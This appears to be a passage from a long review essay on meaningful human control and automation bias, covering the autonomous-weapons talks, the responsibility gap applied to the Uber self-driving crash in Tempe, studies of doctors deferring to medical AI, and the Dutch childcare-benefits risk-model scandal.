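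The talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon and works by consensus. They now explicitly address automation bias. Kahn and colleagues note that a May 2025 draft from the convention's expert group directed states to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible.

In November 2026 the convention's 128 parties met in Geneva for a review conference. Many governments wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons but did not get one. Instead, Jurist reports, the parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, calls the result a minimal consensus, while the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant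 step forward".

The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted binding rules, arguing that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Afterwards, it regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

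Even a binding treaty might not cover the cases that worry critics most. UN guidance defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A Patriot battery in automatic mode comes close to meeting that definition, but Lavender and Maven do not, because a person approves the strike. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore leave a 20-second approval legal unless negotiators also set standards for the approval.

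## A philosophical test of meaningful human control, applied to a fatal self-driving crash

To set a standard for that approval, negotiators would have to specify what the approver must know and be able to do. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology made the best-known philosophical attempt. They took the phrase "meaningful human control" from the arms talks and defined it by two conditions. They wanted to solve an older problem, which is that when an automated system kills someone, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for the death.

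### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this stops being fair once machines learn from experience, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, how such a machine will behave. In his view, society must either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

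Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine, but rejects all three because the programmers could not foresee the choice, the officer did not make it, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

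Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. This would provide someone to blame, but accepting responsibility would not give a general any more control over a weapon she can neither predict nor restrain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask what kind of control would make the blame fair.

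### Responsibility for ordinary actions

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Fischer and Ravizza think that people can be responsible even if prior causes fully determine what they do. In their view, responsibility depends on the process inside the person that led to the action. A person has "guidance control" over an action if this process meets two requirements.

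One condition is that the process responds to reasons. If there were a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a fairly wide range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble outside, know that she should help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her phobia does not respond to the reason, so we don't blame her.

The process must also be the person's own. She has to see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin, because she knew it was random when she chose to rely on it. Brainwashed people fail this requirement because, although their behaviour may respond to reasons, those reasons belong to whoever brainwashed them.

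The coin is a very simple decision-making device outside the person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to weapons, cars and other complex machines, treating them as part of the process by which people act. In this extended form, the first requirement becomes tracking and the second tracing.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a person knows something only if their belief would have been different had the facts been different. A stopped thermometer that happens to show the right temperature does not track it, because the reading would stay the same if the temperature changed.

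For a military drone, one relevant fact is whether children are near the target. The drone's sensors track this fact if two statements are true:

- If children were present, the sensors would report them.
- If no children were present, the sensors would not report any.

The drone must also respond to the reason this fact gives the commander. If the presence of children is a reason to call off the attack, the drone must stop it.

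Both statements are about what *would* happen, so a good record is not enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

By this standard, the 20-second check that +972 described did not track whether a man on the list was a civilian.

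### Tracing

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one person involved in its design or use satisfies both of the following:

1. They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects.

The name "tracing" comes from cases such as drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. With machines, we may also trace it to someone other than the operator, such as a designer who gave the operator a false picture of what the system could do.

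The same person must satisfy both parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Together they have all the necessary understanding, but nobody has enough of it to prevent a disaster, so a responsibility gap remains.

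### A person with a button and a vehicle with no driver

Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but she would press it whatever had triggered the light, so she adds nothing to the system's ability to respond to reasons. If nobody has told her what the button does, she can't satisfy the tracing condition either. She does not control the system, though the engineer who designed the light still might.

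A hypothetical airport shuttle could satisfy both conditions with nobody on board or watching it. It cannot distinguish a person from a suitcase, but it stops for any object, and a fence keeps people off its track. The engineer in charge knows what it cannot do and knows that she would have to answer for an injury. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that a car that can't deal safely with pedestrians might remain under meaningful human control if it had a separate lane without pedestrians.

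Control in this sense does not make a system good. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack, and it does what she wanted, the case meets both conditions even though she is guilty of a crime.

### The crash in Tempe

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their theory on 28 February 2018. Eighteen days later, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any marked crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as a human on the loop, there to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

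The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and an inward-facing camera to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The timeline is from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
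| 6 | | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and suppressed braking for one second | |
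| 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but could not predict her path. Each time her classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside marked crossings. It could still have predicted her path from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

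Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when the delay began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

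The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. With Volvo's standard system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

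That left Vasquez. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, saying a new tablet made note-taking simpler. The change also let Uber run more cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber prohibited drivers from using phones and had a camera pointed at them, but it seldom reviewed the video. When it did, it found 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

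Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the NTSB concluded she had put the phone. Her lawyers later said she was looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. Either way, she was not watching the road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

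The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but this is only partly convincing. The participants in the 1993 simulator experiment missed failures because of other work they had to do, whereas Vasquez had chosen her second task. She also began streaming the show a few minutes before she reached a public road, so her attention did not just drift during the drive. But she had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and complacency probably better explains why watching the show seemed safe than why she glanced at it at any particular moment.

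### Did anyone have meaningful control?

The car failed the tracking condition. Arizona law requires pedestrians outside marked crossings to give way, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. Herzberg's presence was therefore a reason to slow down from the moment she was in danger. But the software's response depended on whether it kept the same label for her from one moment to the next, which has little to do with her safety.

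Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so Uber could argue that the car was never supposed to meet the condition by itself. An attentive driver would probably have supplied the response that the software lacked. But they also expect designers to find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice. Uber could have used its camera to check, and the 18 violations were a warning that some drivers lacked the ability or motivation.

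Tracing is harder to judge. Vasquez's three weeks of training covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummy pedestrians crossing in front of the car. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. Like the drunk driver, she can be held responsible for an earlier decision, in her case to start the show. Uber's engineers knew about the delay and the disabled brakes, and its trainers knew that people cross roads wherever they like. Someone at Uber was surely "in a position to understand" both what the car might do and who would have to answer for it.

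If that is enough, the car met the tracing condition, which then seems too easy to meet. A company could satisfy it by employing one well-informed engineer whom everybody ignores. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also write that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, which is a better test. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager. The engineers relied on the driver to catch what the software missed, and the driver relied on the software, much like the programmers and commanders in the imagined case.

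### The moral crumple zone

In March 2019, a Yavapai County prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (WAMC, 2019). Yavapai County had taken the case because Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest. The prosecutor's office did not explain its finding, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019).

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

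Madeleine Clare Elish, a cultural anthropologist who used to work at the research institute Data & Society, calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

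Vasquez fits this description only in part. She had a working brake pedal and enough time to use it, which is more than the Patriot crews had. But she had no say over the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the missing colleague. She did something wrong, but she also took blame for other people's decisions. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors.

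Matthias and Sparrow feared that nobody would be answerable for a machine's actions because nobody could predict them. In Tempe, the delay and the discarding of position records were ordinary design decisions, and the software carried them out as specified. Several people could have answered for the death, but only one was criminally charged.

### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. They may be those of the user, the designer or the legislator, as long as they are human and relevant. In the Uber case, these reasons conflicted. The engineers wanted to avoid needless hard braking. Their concern had some basis, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB did not attribute those crashes to hard braking. The managers wanted more cars on the road, and pedestrians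 would have wanted the car to brake.

The one-second delay tracked the engineers' reason, a smooth ride, very well. We can say it showed a lack of control only if we first decide that Herzberg's safety mattered more. That moral decision is not difficult, but it does not follow from the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. For cars, they would give traffic law priority over a driver's personal interpretation of it.

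In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make tracking easier to apply to cars that people and software take turns driving. They classify people and their reasons by how they relate to the vehicle's behaviour. This helps a designer list the reasons that might conflict, but not decide which should take priority. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the theory is also ambiguous, and tries to repair it.

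A defender can fairly reply that a theory of control doesn't have to be a complete theory of right and wrong. But because this one leaves some moral questions open, an engineer has to take a moral position to certify a system as "under meaningful human control", and two governments could sign a treaty requiring such control and still disagree about whether the same weapon meets the requirement.

### Is control at the design stage enough?

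Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can control something distant in time and space. They therefore disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The Tempe crash supports their view up to a point. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit Herzberg. A better design would have protected her even with an inattentive driver.

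However, the designers had control only to the extent that their assumptions were right. They relied on an attentive driver and did not plan for people crossing between junctions. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing where they shouldn't, so the company had the evidence it needed to correct the design. Control at the design stage therefore works only if someone keeps comparing the assumptions with what happens on the road and has the power to change the system or stop using it.

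This is a particular problem for the learning machines that worried Matthias. If nobody can understand what a machine may do, it fails the tracing condition and is not under meaningful human control, even if a senior person has accepted responsibility in advance for whatever it does. The theory does not close the responsibility gap in that case, but it gives a reason not to deploy the machine.

### Can engineers measure it?

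Volvo's simulation in effect tested tracking by changing the facts and checking whether the car responded. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that designers should set a reasonable threshold, not whether 17 successes out of 20 would meet it. Tracing is even harder to measure, because a written exam can test whether a driver knows the rules but not whether she will feel responsible on her seventy-fourth trip.

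Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to give engineers something more concrete in *Meaningful human control* (2022). They proposed four properties:

1. The system has an explicitly defined set of morally significant situations in which it should operate.
2. The people and the software have appropriate and compatible representations of the situation and of each other.
3. The responsibility that a person bears matches their ability and authority to control the system.
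4. There are explicit links between the software's actions and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

An auditor could have checked these before the crash, and Uber would have done badly. Its rules for testing in Tempe covered speed, weather and road type but did not restrict testing at night, and the software did not properly account for people crossing outside marked crossings. While the car was moving, the tablet showed Vasquez only the route and the car's progress, so even if she had been watching the road, she would not have known that the software was repeatedly losing track of Herzberg's path. The software had no information about where Vasquez was looking. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and added a camera that triggered a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

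Words like "appropriate" and "matches" still require judgement, and the list does not settle whose reasons should take priority. But the third property improves on the original theory. Tracing requires only that at least one person has the right understanding, so a system could meet that condition even if all the blame fell on someone else. If responsibility has to match ability and authority, Uber could still have held Vasquez responsible for watching the road, but it would have had to take responsibility for the brakes itself.

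## Doctors reading scans and heart sounds with AI

A radiologist who reads a scan with AI is looking at the evidence, unlike Vasquez, who missed a hazard on a road she was not watching. The radiologist has also trained for years to interpret scans and can reject the software's answer, so doctors should be unusually good at checking a machine. Researchers can measure how well they do it, because a biopsy or an expert panel often establishes the correct diagnosis.

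### Planted errors in mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the best-known experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues ran in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct so that it would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

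| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

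The radiologists had advice in both columns, so the gap between the columns combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones, and we can't tell how well the radiologists would have done alone. A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), had nine readers examine 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't.

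In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathologists, most with over 15 years' experience, worked with a real AI that made its own mistakes. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate visible. Their average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12.

But a pathologist often needs to know whether a sample is above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of 560 assessments, participants started on the opposite side of that threshold from the AI and then switched to its side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. This can happen even when the AI improves estimates on average, as it did here, because a small shift can push a borderline estimate across the threshold.

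Those 38 cases give the study's automation bias rate of 7%. The true rate could be higher, since the 560 assessments include many where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. It could also be lower, since people may give different estimates for the same image two weeks apart, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure that variation.

The study also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one sees. When the AI's estimate was 10 points higher, the pathologist's final estimate was about 4.4 points higher. When the pathologist's own earlier estimate was 10 points higher, the final estimate was 5.5 points higher. This is close to averaging the two, which is sensible when the advice is as good as one's own judgement. But pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, though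 by less. A ten-second countdown raised the AI's effect from 4.1 points to 4.8. Pathologists did not abandon right answers more often under the countdown, but when they did, their average error was 28 points, compared with 19 without it.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A hospital's AI can also get worse after doctors have learned to trust it, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice. Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

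In reality, the researchers had edited the recommendations by hand. The recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the last block, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to classify each recording and rate their confidence before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means adding a step that makes people think for themselves. The remedy is appealing because people who have already committed to an answer have at least considered the evidence.

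Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The answers the second group gave before seeing the advice did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings do not explain the fall. From the second block onwards, participants did better than the AI but worse than they would have done without it.

Cognitive forcing, which required participants to decide before seeing the AI's answer, showed no sign of the expected benefit. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so a participant's accuracy equals the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. Participants who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65%, and those in the cognitive forcing group rejected 52%. With 24 people in each group, the size of that difference is uncertain.

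The likely reason is that cognitive forcing addresses weak automation bias, where people don't look at the evidence. These participants showed the strong form, in which they listened to the recording, often reached the right answer, and then gave it up. They also lost confidence in their own first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

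Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) also found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

At first, it was reasonable to defer to the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone is right about 80% of recordings, the AI is right about 96%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 22 recordings in 100, and the AI will be right about 19 of those. If the AI is instead always wrong, they will disagree on 80 in 100, and the doctor will be right about all of those. She can't tell from a single disagreement whether the AI is usually right or always wrong, but she can tell by counting how often they disagree, even if she never learns the correct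 diagnoses.

Software could keep that count of disagreements more reliably than a busy doctor. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. But counting disagreements requires doctors to record their own answers before they see the AI's. So cognitive forcing might be worth keeping to monitor the system, even though it failed to protect individual decisions.

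The same participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, the AI made one mistake in ten recordings and participants made almost two, so they must have overturned at least about a tenth of its correct answers. A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a drop in accuracy from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, and a doctor in a clinic could also examine the patient.

### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

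To take over from a failing AI, doctors must stay good at the job without it. Bengio and colleagues take their example of deskilling from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marked suspected growths on the screen and switched on or off automatically depending on the date.

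Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3%, also lower than before the AI was introduced,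 but not significantly. This pattern could arise if doctors had lost skill and the AI helped them, or if a change in patients lowered both rates. A comparison group of similar doctors who never received the AI would have helped to separate the two explanations.

If the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to its markings and searched less carefully on days without them. That seems more plausible than "deskilling", because they had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused, and cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such a system. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so the drop seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

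In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
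| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any harm may disappear once they stop using it altogether. But their own result is not conclusive either. For the experienced doctors, it is compatible with a fall to about 23%. The AI had also not helped these doctors, who may have paid it little attention, in which case they were unlikely to lose much when it was removed. The inexperienced doctors gained up to two years' practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies give some reason to worry about doctors who switch between working with and without AI, but little evidence of lasting damage.

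The Polish data also make trials of AI harder to interpret. In a trial covering only the second period, the AI would appear to raise adenoma detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but the same doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had the AI.

### Trials in which AI did better

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

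Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do with it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026). Doctors later diagnosed interval cancers, which are those found before the next screening or within two years, in another 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Screening with AI therefore caught 80.5% of cancers, while standard screening caught 73.8%. Both groups had the same rate of false alarms among women without cancer.

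The trial is also a large test for omission errors. When the AI sends a mammogram to only one radiologist, that radiologist can infer that the risk is low and might look less carefully. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have risen. They were 12% lower, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial can't establish that AI prevents interval cancers, but it makes a large increase unlikely.

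A higher detection rate is not purely a benefit. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. This is less of a concern because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every mammogram. Another trial in the same review, ScreenTrustCAD, found that AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a range of 0.93 to 1.04).

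*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 19.9% for a panel of 21 doctors. However, the doctors were generalists working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out.

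Those restrictions probably widened the gap. The AI and the doctors also worked separately, so the comparison does not show what happens when a doctor checks the AI's diagnosis.

### When to defer and when to override

Doctors can fail to benefit from AI advice even when it is very accurate. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. The AI rated severe narrowing as highly probable in every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases without the AI and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their mistakes were in patients whose pressure readings made the narrowing look milder than it was, and these mistakes persisted even with the AI's correct warnings. The AI also flagged some moderate cases, so accepting every warning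 would have caused a few errors, but far fewer than the cardiologists made.

Whether a physician should defer to an AI depends on which of them is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of emergency cases, a physician is right in 50%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the AI four times out of five. Like the loan officer, the physician then needs more than a vague doubt to override it. But if she knows that the AI has relied on an out-of-date medication list, its average accuracy is no longer a good guide to this patient's case, and she may well be right to override it.

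The calculation also assumes that the AI still works as well as it did in testing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read them, but raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence patients' care, and found that the new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the threshold at which it flagged a mammogram.

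## Officials deciding on benefits and child protection with risk scores

Many officials who decide on benefits or child protection use risk scores, which rank cases by how likely something is to be wrong, such as an incorrect claim or a child in danger. These officials seldom get evidence as clear as a biopsy, which can eventually show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. In the best-known failure, Dutch officials reviewed the claims that software had flagged, yet the tax authority still wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

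### How the Dutch model chose families

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so even honest parents may have to repay some of it. From 2011, politicians pushed the tax authority to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

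Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk model that the authority introduced in 2013. Its developers compared past applications that turned out to be correct with ones that did not, and chose several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Each factor that applied to a new application added points to its score. The authority approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official.

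The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament in a letter that until November 2019 the model ran every month, just before the payments went out. It covered housing benefit as well as childcare. If the model selected an application, the family got no payment until an official had dealt with it. Officials reviewed about 79,000 people this way between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. Foreign nationality could never trigger a review by itself, but it was linked to another factor, the age of a person's citizen service number, which the authority used to work out how long someone had been in the country.

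### What the reviewers knew and what they could do

The officials did not know why an application had scored highly, but they could request documents and check them against the legal conditions. The model only determined whose papers an official would examine, whereas the loan officer's model proposed a refusal. In his letter, the minister stresses that staff always decided on entitlement. The researcher Ben Green has criticised this sort of reassurance for lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms.

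Until the end of 2019, officials applied the law strictly. If a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of their share of the childcare costs, the official could stop the benefit and reclaim it. According to Amnesty International, a missing signature was enough for the authority to take back everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros. The authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its detection methods, so it had a financial reason to find against parents.

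Poorer families owed the most because they had received the most. On childcare costing €20,000 a year, a parent reimbursed at 96% would have to return €19,200, while one on the lowest rate of 33.3% would return €6,660. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters, and who owed more than €3,000, automatically received a second label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. Nobody checked whether the second label was accurate. The authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

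Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

### Was this automation bias?

Automation bias was probably not the main problem. A missing signature was a real flaw, and a sceptical official who ignored the score would have found it and applied the same rule. Some officials may have assumed that a high score meant the computer had detected a problem, but we would need to know how they treated similar applications without a high score to establish that.

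The model could do harm even if every reviewer was careful. Suppose 10% of applications contain a small paperwork mistake, whatever the applicant's nationality. If officials review 20 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 60 of every 1,000 foreign ones, they will penalise 2 Dutch applicants and 6 foreign ones without misreading any documents. More careful reviews cannot correct this, because the unfairness comes from who is selected for review. If the model then learns from the officials' findings, its training data will contain three times as many mistakes per 1,000 foreign applicants as per 1,000 Dutch ones. The Dutch model did include a self-learning algorithm.

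Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants of that nationality. At least 97% of those investigated had not been part of the alert. Amnesty International therefore treats the model as only one part of the scandal.

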